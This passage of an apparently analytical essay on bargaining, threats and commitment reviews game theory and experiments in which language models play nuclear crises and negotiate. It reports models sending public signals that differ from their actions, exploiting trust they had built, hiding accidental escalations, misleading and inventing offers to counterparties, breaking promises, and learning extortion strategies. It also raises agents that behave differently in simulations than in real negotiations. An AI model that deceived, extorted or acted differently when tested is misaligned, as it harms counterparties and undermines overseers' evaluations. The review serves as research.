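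The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later surveys left this out because a real system might have an override.

Automation did not clearly strengthen the threat under the critical-risk rule. In the first survey, it raised the estimated danger of defying Russia by about 12 points and of complying by about 13. The gap between the two, which gives a target a reason to comply, hardly changed. Yet the share of people strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 11 to 20 percent. Perhaps they were more frightened and did not consider whether complying would keep them safe.

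The members of Parliament thought Russia about equally likely to carry out either threat, at 39 percent, but were more willing to back down from the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. In every version, Western intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, it had also confirmed that the system was on. A real government might not know whether the machine was on or whether someone could still stop it.

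### Teaching the other side to give in

Many AI systems learn by trial and error, repeating whatever has brought them high rewards. Such a learner gives its opponent a reason to be stubborn. Suppose A is always firm in the 100-point game, and B, the learner, starts out firm half the time. B gets 20 points when it is flexible and nothing when it is firm, so it gradually learns to be flexible. If its chance of being firm falls by a tenth after each round, then by the seventh round A has earned slightly more in total than it would have from even splits. After that, A's average approaches 80 points a round.

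In the reputation models, B gives in because it comes to believe that A is obstinate. This learner has no beliefs about A, so it never considers holding out to see whether A will change.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a subtler way to exploit a learner. They considered a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player can choose her moves so that her average gain above 1 point is always, say, three times her opponent's, whatever he does. She needs to remember only the previous round:

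| What happened in the last round | Her chance of cooperating now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| She cooperated and he defected | 1/2 |
| She defected and he cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Since their gains rise and fall together, he does best by cooperating every time. She then defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points, while he averages 1.91. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that improved its own score in small steps against a player who demanded five times its gain. In every run, the learner eventually gave her the highest score her strategy allowed. But she can't demand too much, because as her multiple rises, his best score falls towards 1 and he loses his reason to cooperate.

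If a player can still change her strategy, an opponent who realises this can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, which makes the game like an ultimatum game. But refusing won't help him if she has set her strategy and "gone to lunch". The owner of an AI agent could do much the same by deploying it with a fixed strategy and no way to update it.

Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each insists on three times the other's gain, neither can gain anything, and both average 1 point. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that these strategies are unstable in an evolving population. Extortioners could do better by recognising one another, but only until their opponents evolved ways to defeat the recognition.

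In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a machine. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have from constant mutual cooperation. People may see less point in punishing a machine, since it has no feelings to hurt and may be unable to change. Stubbornness can also be a defence against extortion. *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies that can lead an extortioner to offer fairer terms.

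### Is it better to learn slowly?

Evolution can also favour the side that adapts more slowly. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) modelled two species that benefit from each other and found that the slower-evolving one is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. The name contrasts with the Red Queen effect, in which rivals such as hosts and parasites must evolve quickly to keep up with each other.

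In the 100-point game, it helps to learn slowly when both sides are making concessions and quickly when both are raising their demands. Suppose two learners each start out firm 80 percent of the time. Both do badly, so both become more flexible. The faster learner is the first to fall below 60 percent, where its opponent does better by being firm. The slower learner then becomes firm again and ends up with 80 points. But if both start out firm only 30 percent of the time, both become firmer, and the faster learner passes 60 percent first and wins.

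An agent can also take account of how its opponent learns. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis on how learning agents handle conflicts of interest, explains that conventional methods overlook how others will change their behaviour in response. An agent quickly learns that defecting benefits it, but has more trouble detecting the damage to later cooperation. Methods with "opponent-learning awareness" account for how the agent's actions influence its opponent's learning.

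The same ability can serve extortion or cooperation. In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues reported that an agent trained to influence its opponent's learning discovered Press and Dyson's extortion strategy when it played simple learners, while two such agents learned to cooperate with each other. Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi extended the approach to language models in 2025. Their agents steered opponents into exploitable behaviour in competitive games and improved the joint result in cooperative ones. In 2026 Marissa Weis and colleagues found that agents that adapted during play were vulnerable to extortion, but that the pressure led them to cooperate when both sides tried to influence each other.

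### Can an agent gain by being hard to simulate?

An opponent that can run a copy of an agent in advance may know what the agent will do before choosing its own move. This clearly hurts the agent in a game of pure conflict, but it can help the agent in the 100-point game. If A always simulates B and then makes the best reply, B can be firm and A will settle for 20, just as if B had moved first. Kovařík and colleagues note that in games of this kind, the ability to simulate can remove the equilibrium that the simulator would have preferred. Their model assumes that the simulator always makes the best reply to what it learns, so it can't threaten to be firm whatever the simulation shows.

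An agent that chooses at random may be only partly predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can foresee the output of a robot's random number generator will win every time. If the generator is private, the opponent can learn only that each move has a one-in-three chance, which gives them no advantage.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses an investment example to show that private randomness can also destroy trust. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will handle the money. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her money. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. If the simulation is cheap enough and reveals exactly what the robot will do, both can profit on average.

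Now suppose Alice can learn only the robot's odds of cooperating. Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and she would still lend to it. He can keep lowering the figure to about 83 percent, where she just breaks even on the loan. But then she can't recover the $2,000 cost of a simulation, so she won't pay for one, and without it she has no reason to trust Bob. She keeps her money, and Bob misses out on the $20,000 he could have made honestly.

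Bob is better off if Alice can also make a more cautious loan, which gains her $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it defects. If the robot's chance of cooperating falls below about 88 percent, she will switch to the cautious loan, which is worth less to Bob. He therefore has a reason to keep the chance above that level, and Alice can make enough to pay for the simulation.

Randomness can help both sides when one of them has a secret to protect. In an example from the 2023 paper, two partners could start a profitable company, but one of them would steal the money if she could guess the other's password. If she can simulate him exactly, she will know the password, so he won't join her. If he can choose the password at random and keep that choice private, the partnership becomes possible.

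None of this gives an agent a reason to randomise its demands in the 100-point game, where a player gains nothing by leaving its opponent unsure. Randomising would make more sense for a threat that is too damaging to carry out every time. A program could then serve as Schelling's roulette box, and the target could check the odds in the code.

All of these results assume that the agent can't tell a simulation from the real negotiation. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable. An agent that could tell the difference might pass for an obstinate type by refusing to compromise in the simulation, while remaining free to compromise in the real negotiation.

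### Do gains in coercive skill cancel out?

The abilities that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce. Dafoe and colleagues note that understanding other agents helps in finding their weaknesses, and that commitment makes both threats and promises credible. They still expect broad improvements in these abilities to do more good than harm. They argue that if both sides get better at coercion, the gains will largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train hard, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They think this argument is strongest when coercion merely moves wealth between parties. For more destructive abilities, they rely partly on deterrence, since leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards each other.

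The chess comparison leaves out the losses from deadlock. Two chess players are no worse off when both improve, but two bargainers who both learn to bind themselves to demanding 80 points will get nothing. Even the equally matched players in Abreu and Gul's model, who nearly always reach a deal, lose part of its value to delay.

Better commitment technology could also prevent such losses, as the copy-matching programs do in the 100-point game. Much depends on whether agents find it easier to make conditional agreements or one-sided demands. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than those one party can make alone. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues foresee an arms race in commitments among AI assistants.

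Baumann argues that intelligence does not automatically make an agent good at bargaining, so even highly intelligent agents could end up in a deadlock that hurts them all. People have been intelligent enough to master their environment and have still failed to prevent wars. Some of the reasons he gives for these failures, such as incompatible commitments and mistaken beliefs about the other side, could apply to AI agents too. He accepts, however, that the ability to cooperate is often useful, so agents might acquire it in training.

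Another reason is that agents may disagree about what is fair. Suppose A and B have 100 points to divide, but A can use no more than 50. A favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains and gives them 50 each. B favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have received. Since that maximum is 50 for A and 100 for B, A gets 33 and B gets 67. If A insists on 50 and B on 67, they can't agree, even though neither has bluffed or miscalculated.

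## How do language models behave when threats and reputation matter?

Many of the AI agents that companies now deploy run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. That writing includes decades of work on nuclear strategy, so a model may have learned Schelling's ideas without anyone intending it. Researchers have tested how these models use threats and reputations by having them play out simulated crises and negotiate prices, mostly against each other.

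### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne scored each option, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Each side also publicly signalled what it intended to do, which did not have to match its private choice. Before choosing, the models wrote an assessment of the opponent's honesty and a prediction of its next move. They could see what the opponent had signalled and done over the last five turns, and reminders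 of major betrayals lasted longer.

The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps further up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was unintended.

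The wins below exclude games between copies of the same model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in all games | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the public signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| How often opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" | 46% | 51% | 26% |
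| Turns in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |

### Did unpredictability help Gemini?

Gemini won the fewest games. It departed from its signals half the time, doing less than it had announced about as often as it did more. It often presented this as deliberate. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." In another it claimed that its show of bravado hid cold calculation, which Payne compares to Nixon's madman strategy.

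This character came from Payne's briefing for one of the two countries, State Beta, which described its leader as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". On the first turn of one game, Gemini repeated that phrase and wrote that it used this style intentionally, as a tool. The other country's briefing warned of an erratic opponent with a dangerously high tolerance for risk. On the third turn of another game, GPT-5.2 cited Gemini's "leadership profile" when it called Gemini erratic. Some of Gemini's reputation therefore came from Payne's briefings rather than Gemini's actions.

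The briefing can't explain everything, because each model played both countries in several games. GPT-5.2 sometimes played Beta too, but it hardly ever treated unpredictability as a strategy.

Gemini's losses are also weak evidence that unpredictability does harm. Gemini lost five of its six games against Claude but won three of six against GPT-5.2. A player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer of twelve, as Gemini did, about 19 percent of the time. In games with deadlines, Gemini won slightly more often than Claude. Gemini was also the worst forecaster, missing its opponent's action by 149 points on average, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.2. It may have lost because it misjudged its opponents rather than because they couldn't predict its actions. Comparing only three models that differ in many ways can't isolate the effect of one trait.

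### Was Claude building trust in order to break it?

Claude's diplomatic and conventional actions matched what it had announced 84 percent of the time. But it went further than announced in 70 percent of its mid-level nuclear actions and 60 percent of its most extreme ones. In one game it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward and instead threatened to destroy cities. Payne sees this as a sophisticated strategy in which Claude earned trust while little was at stake and exploited it later.

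Some of the pattern may come from how Payne measured it. In his overall figures, an action matches a signal if their scores are within 50 points. Conventional options are mostly 10 points apart, so a model could miss by several steps and still match. Most nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so missing by a single step usually counts as a mismatch. If Payne used the same margin here, any model would have looked less reliable at higher levels. The margin doesn't explain why Claude nearly always erred on the aggressive side, but sorting turns by how extreme the action was might, because it tends to pick out turns on which the action went beyond the signal.

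It is also unclear how much the deception helped. According to Payne's detailed account of the rules, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted. A mild signal therefore could not mislead an opponent on the same turn, though a record of mild signals might affect the opponent's later forecasts. Claude would have gained territory by taking the more extreme action even if it had announced every move truthfully.

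### A reputation for restraint

Opponents found GPT-5.2 the most credible of the three models, and in games without a deadline, they believed it would hold back. It lost all four of those games against other models. In a game against Claude, it wrote that it would not "initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available". Schelling's visibly reasonable bargainer has the same weakness. In an earlier study using repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that OpenAI's models were similarly cooperative, and that this hurt them badly against hostile opponents.

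Deadlines led GPT-5.2 to escalate further. The median of its most extreme action in each game rose from 175 points (forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons) to 900, and it won six of eight games. In one of those wins, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had recently failed to carry out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

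In another game, GPT-5.2 threatened Gemini's forces with nuclear weapons on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had usually done less than it signaled. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. GPT-5.2's public signal on turn 19 matched its choice exactly, and the reasons it gave were about avoiding defeat rather than surprising Gemini.

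A deadline gives a rational player a reason to change its behaviour, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn. Selten's chain store likewise has no use for a reputation in the last town. GPT-5.2 reasoned in much the same way on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, writing that "there is no future turn to recover".

But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. One told the leader that defeat would mean the overthrow of the government and that "all options must be considered". Another said that success required nuclear action before the enemy struck. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

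Luck may also have contributed to GPT-5.2's wins. In two of them, an accident on the final turn raised its choice to all-out nuclear war. Since the rules reward the more extreme action, such an accident could only help the side that had it.

### Why did threats so seldom work?

Payne could observe the opponent's next move after 268 of the models' nuclear-level actions, which ranged from announcements that nuclear weapons were under consideration to actual strikes. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of these actions, and after 4 of the 28 at the level of nuclear strikes and above. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Their most accommodating choice was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

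The models also issued 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of them. Claude made 34 of these threats and GPT-5.2 made 241, often without following through. But their success rates were almost the same, at 29 percent for Claude and 27 percent for GPT-5.2, so a record of carrying out threats evidently made little difference to the opponent's next move.

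Payne concludes that threats more often provoke escalation than compliance, but the rules of his game would produce much the same result. A side that backed down while the other pressed on lost territory and got nothing in return. It had no assurance that the opponent would stop, because the game had no settlement short of surrender that would make it stop. The critical-risk rule also requires punishment to be much worse than compliance, but the game recorded a player who gave up its territory as just as defeated as one who lost it to nuclear strikes. The scenarios also included warnings that appearing weak would lead allies to defect one after another.

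In *Age of LLM* (2026), another war game, language models fight each other with incomplete information about the enemy's position. The researchers first drew a similar conclusion, describing the results as a "failure of deterrence", but withdrew it after deciding that the game's mechanics largely explained the results.

Payne's finding that mutual credibility can speed up a war rests on even less evidence. Two copies of Claude that found each other credible reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios were different.

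Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some described an advantage in keeping quiet. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had opened a "'madman' window", since the opponent might now think it would escalate unpredictably. Gemini, playing against itself, planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was. Opponents did tend to treat accidents as deliberate aggression, which could make a threat more frightening but weakens assurance.

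### The same crisis, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and gave each model every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of their answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. In Payne's tournament, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 95 percent of games. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a game counts if either side reaches that level even once, and a long game gives each side many chances to do so. Payne's counts imply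 that only about 4 to 11 percent of individual choices were at that level or above, and these include threats to destroy cities as well as actual strikes.

The models were often unpredictable without any strategic purpose. They gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 42 percent of the prompts, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight, giving identical answers to 72 percent of the prompts, compared with 47 percent for GPT-5.2 and Claude. It also recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model. Payne's tournament used a different version of Gemini, but the consistency of this one is another reason to doubt that erratic behaviour is a fixed trait of Gemini models.

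On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when assigned to advise North Korea and 10 percent when assigned to advise the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences between countries may be strategically sensible, since real countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, increasing the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek, by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7, and not significantly for the rest.

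The language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a board game in which a nuclear launch was always the best move, and some recommended it far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when it was a move in a game. Payne's models may also have been less restrained because they were playing a game.

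### Does a firm price pay?

Bargaining over money gives clearer results, because each side's gain is easy to measure. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a program designed for the task traded coloured chips in groups of three. The program made aggressive offers that other copies of it often rejected, yet groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 percent of the possible gains. In the medium version of the game, groups of language models reached 62 percent at best and people 59 percent. The models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted. No group mixed different kinds of player, so the experiment did not test whether the program could exploit a language model.

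In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six different models bargain against each other over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, with 20 games for each pairing. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents both as a buyer and as a seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

In another 100 games between copies of the same model, the seller's opening price strongly predicted the final price. The correlation was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean the two prices always ranked in the same order. A seller might conclude that it should open high and hold firm.

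The correlation that Ríos and colleagues found between opening and final prices does not show that a higher opening price leads to a better deal for the seller, because the way they calculated it could produce much of it. They expressed both prices as positions between the seller's and the buyer's limits, which changed from game to game. If every seller opened at 50 and every pair settled at 48, the two positions would still rise and fall together as the limits changed. Sellers did often open at 50 or another round number. To show that opening higher leads to a better deal, the experimenters would have to set the opening price at random.

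Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found another weakness that a stubborn opponent might exploit. They had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, but two of the models typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum.

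The researchers then changed how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were, but the models mostly ignored these changes. In one version, the buyer had a good alternative and no need to hurry, yet two of the four models typically agreed on $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. In the experiments described earlier, having alternatives protected people against angry or stubborn opponents. An agent that overlooks its alternatives lacks that protection. These models were small even when the study appeared, so larger ones may do better.

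### What happens when an agent acts angry?

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, instructed buyer and seller agents to display one of five emotions or gave them no emotional instruction. The agents ran on five older models and haggled over 350 real products. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed. The table shows the results by the buyer's emotion, including the average discount from the retail price when the agents made a deal.

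| Buyer | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average discount |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Surprised | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Sad | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 0% |

If a failed negotiation counts as no discount, happy buyers saved about 2.9 percent of the retail price on average, neutral buyers 1.3 percent and angry buyers nothing.

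Sellers cut their prices about twice as fast per round for an angry buyer as for a neutral one, though talks with angry buyers were little more than half as long. Buyers had the final say, and 87 percent of the angry buyers' negotiations ended in rejection. Their instructions told them to respond firmly as well as to show anger, but leaving out the instruction about firmness made little difference, so the word "anger" was apparently enough to make a buyer refuse.

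*Deal Me Maybe* shows that an agent told to seem angry may also become unwilling to make a deal. An owner who wants a language model to bluff would therefore have to make sure it stops pretending when the other side gives way. Van Kleef's experiments avoided this problem because a computer program made the angry buyer's offers.

Choosing the right moment to show emotion may help a model negotiate. *EmoDistill* (2026), a study of debt negotiations between models, finds that the value of an emotion depends on whether it suits the state of the talks and how the agent expresses it in words.

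### Ignorance, lies and training

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargained over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller both named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint as soon as the buyer's price matched or exceeded the seller's. In some negotiations, one agent knew its opponent's price limit, while the opponent knew only a range.

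Game theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the gains from trade. The opposite happened with every model:

| Model | Uninformed buyer | Informed seller | Uninformed seller | Informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 29% | 68% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 28% | 64% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 33% | 62% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 41% | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 42% | 64% | 35% |

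Ignorance seems to have helped mainly against an opponent who knew more. When neither side knew the other's limit, GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models split the gains almost evenly.

This looks like one of Schelling's cases, in which one party can't understand and the other has to accommodate it, but there may be a simpler reason. A seller that knows the buyer's limit also knows that asking for more is pointless, so it may open with a price the buyer could accept. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's cost may open with an offer far below it. If each then moves towards the other, the final price favours the side with the more extreme opening. Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise report that informed agents conceded towards extreme prices set by uninformed ones. A rational seller would use its knowledge to wait for a better offer.

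Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar failure in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side knew the other's. The models' written reasoning showed that they had identified those priorities correctly, but they used the information to please the other side without asking for enough in return.

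The informed agents in the price negotiations also tried to mislead their opponents. Another model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3. One Claude seller that could have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a "fair price". The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, but the informed agents still got less than half of the gains. The study had no group of honest agents for comparison, so it is unclear whether the informed agents would have done even worse by telling the truth.

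Outright invention seems less common. In the house sale, the model that did this most often made up an outside offer in 7 percent of negotiations, compared with 3 percent for people. But *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that leading models readily break public promises when it benefits them, which makes their promises a poor commitment device. None of these experiments gave the models a way to bind themselves, such as the forfeits and locked instructions described earlier, so they show how models bluff but not how well they could commit.

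Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained agents by rewarding them for profit, which got the agents better deals but made them less honest. When the buyer and seller trained together, they became aggressive instead of learning to split the gains evenly. The results favoured the seller, and the two sides together gained less than untrained agents had. The five untrained models had already reached a deal in at least 97 percent of their negotiations, so tougher bargaining could hardly increase the total gains. It could only change how the two sides divided them, or destroy some of them when talks failed.

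## What happens when both sides commit themselves?

If the first bargainer to commit himself gets most of the gains, both sides have reason to hurry, and both may commit themselves before either hears from the other. In Schelling's example, the buyer and seller sent their binding vows by letter and could end up with no sale for this reason.

Both sides are more likely to commit themselves when letters travel slowly compared with how long the two sides wait before committing. Suppose each side picks a random moment in the same ten days to commit itself and send word by letter, but gives way if the other's letter arrives first. Both will end up committed 19 percent of the time if letters take one day, and 75 percent of the time if they take five.

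In the 100-point game, a player should hold back once he thinks it more than 60 percent likely that the other has already signed. It therefore helps to seem as if you may have signed by accident. Schelling noted that a person who can't receive messages may gain by seeming not to know that he is cut off, because the other side will then fear making a commitment that conflicts with one he made unwittingly.

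### How often do firm players collide?

Two evenly matched players in the 100-point game are each firm 60 percent of the time because at that rate the risks balance. Being firm gains a player 30 points against a flexible opponent (80 instead of 50) and costs 20 against a firm one (0 instead of 20), and 40 percent of 30 equals 60 percent of 20. The same calculation works for other demands:

| Firm demand | Chance that each is firm | Chance of collision | Average for each player |
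|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Players are firm more often when the firm demand is larger. A larger demand wins more from a flexible opponent, and a player loses less by defying a firm one, who would have left little anyway. In every row both players would be better off with 50 each, but neither can rely on the other to be flexible.

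Both players are less likely to insist at the same time when the outcome of doing so is worse. Suppose each player loses 100 points when both insist on 80, instead of getting nothing. Each then insists only 20 percent of the time, both insist 4 percent of the time, and each player's average payoff rises from 32 to 44 points. But this assumes that each knows how likely the other is to insist. If each thinks the chance is 10 percent, both will insist and each will lose 100 points.

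### Commitments that might not hold

Real commitments are less certain than Schelling's vows. A union leader who promises his members a large raise may not know until later whether they would forgive him for accepting less. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) presents the first formal model of this uncertainty. In the model, two bargainers state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much he would lose by backing down, and then decides whether to do so.

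Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyses a version in which backing down carries either no penalty or one so large that it is never worthwhile. Each player turns out to be stuck with probability *q*. If only one player is stuck, the other accepts what is left. If neither is stuck and both back down, each takes what the other offered and they split the remainder.

Suppose *q* is 20 percent and both players plan to ask for 50 out of 100 points. A considers asking for 60 instead:

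| Who turns out to be stuck | Chance | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 55 |
| Only A | 16% | 60 |
| Only B | 16% | 50 |
| Both | 4% | 0 |

A averages 52.8, so asking for 60 beats asking for 50. B can reason the same way. In an equilibrium that Dutta constructs, both ask for 60, the deal fails 4 percent of the time, and each averages 48. These figures are the same as for a firm demand of 60 in the 100-point game, except that here the deal fails because of bad luck rather than a deliberate random choice.

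Dutta proves that whenever *q* is below 50 percent, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure. Overreaching is riskier when commitments are more likely to hold. If *q* were 60 percent, asking for 60 against an opponent who asks for 50 would bring A an average of only 35, so an even split could last. Crawford's original results follow the same pattern. But at 60 percent there is also an equilibrium in which both players ask for 80 and the deal fails 36 percent of the time. A stronger commitment device can therefore lead to no failures at all or to far more of them.

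Weak commitment devices rarely cause deadlock between two players because both are seldom bound to their demands at once. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, shows that as the power to commit shrinks to nothing, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution. In the 100-point game, that would be an even split between equally placed players. Larger groups have more difficulty reaching agreement efficiently. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, find that when everyone must consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to bind.

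### Choosing to commit

In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) found that two negotiators could fail to agree if each was able to make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost, even when both knew exactly how much there was to divide and that the other was rational.

The cost of commitment makes an even split unstable. If B has bound itself to take 50 points, A can get the other 50 without binding itself, and so avoids the cost. But if A stays unbound, B would rather bind itself to take everything. In the two stable outcomes where neither side randomizes, one side takes the whole surplus.

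In the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, they will probably both commit themselves and fail to agree, even though neither has misunderstood anything. Suppose that a player loses 1 point by committing itself, that a committed player demands all 100 points, and that two uncommitted players split them evenly. Each player then commits itself 98 percent of the time, both do so 96 percent of the time, and each averages 1 point.

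In their 2008 version, Ellingsen and Miettinen also let commitments fail at random. Both sides then demand everything. A player whose opponent demands everything loses nothing if both commitments hold, because it would get nothing by giving in, so it may as well demand everything too. If each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*, the talks break down with probability *q*², which is 81 percent when *q* is 90 percent.

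Dutta questions why a negotiator would be forced to back down with a fixed probability, whatever the other side did. A negotiator who could see that his opponent was about to give in would have every reason to stand firm. In Dutta's own model, the cost of backing down can take any value from zero to more than the whole pie, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly after stating their demands. Dutta gives the example of the activist Anna Hazare, who made demands about an anti-corruption bill that the Indian government had rejected. At first nobody knew which way public opinion would swing. Rallies and polls then showed that Hazare had much more to lose by retreating, and the government gave way.

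Under these assumptions, demanding more also has the disadvantage of making the other side more likely to hold out. The more A demands, the less B would get by conceding. If both face the same penalty for backing down, the player who demanded noticeably less either wins or ends up in a deadlock because the penalty is too high for either to back down. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, and incompatible demands disappear in equilibrium. They also disappear if the penalties are independent, as long as high penalties are likely enough.

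So the theory allows anything from near-certain breakdown to no breakdown. The outcome depends heavily on whether bargainers expect a more extreme demand to meet more resistance.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of people divided 12 euros. One person, the proposer, made a final offer, and if the deal failed he got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first bind themselves, simultaneously and irrevocably, to a minimum share. A selfish proposer has no reason to do this, since he will see the responder's minimum before making his offer and can match it. The responder should therefore demand 10 euros.

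Both sides mostly committed themselves to about half. In the later rounds they lost almost nothing, while people playing the ordinary ultimatum game kept losing money to rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think the best explanations are reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity.

The experiment is good evidence that people with perfect commitment devices can avoid making incompatible demands. But agreement was easier for them because they knew the exact sum, could practise on a series of partners, and had an obvious answer in 6 euros each. Two companies dividing the profits of a joint venture, or two governments dividing a sea, may disagree about what counts as half.

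### Commitment races

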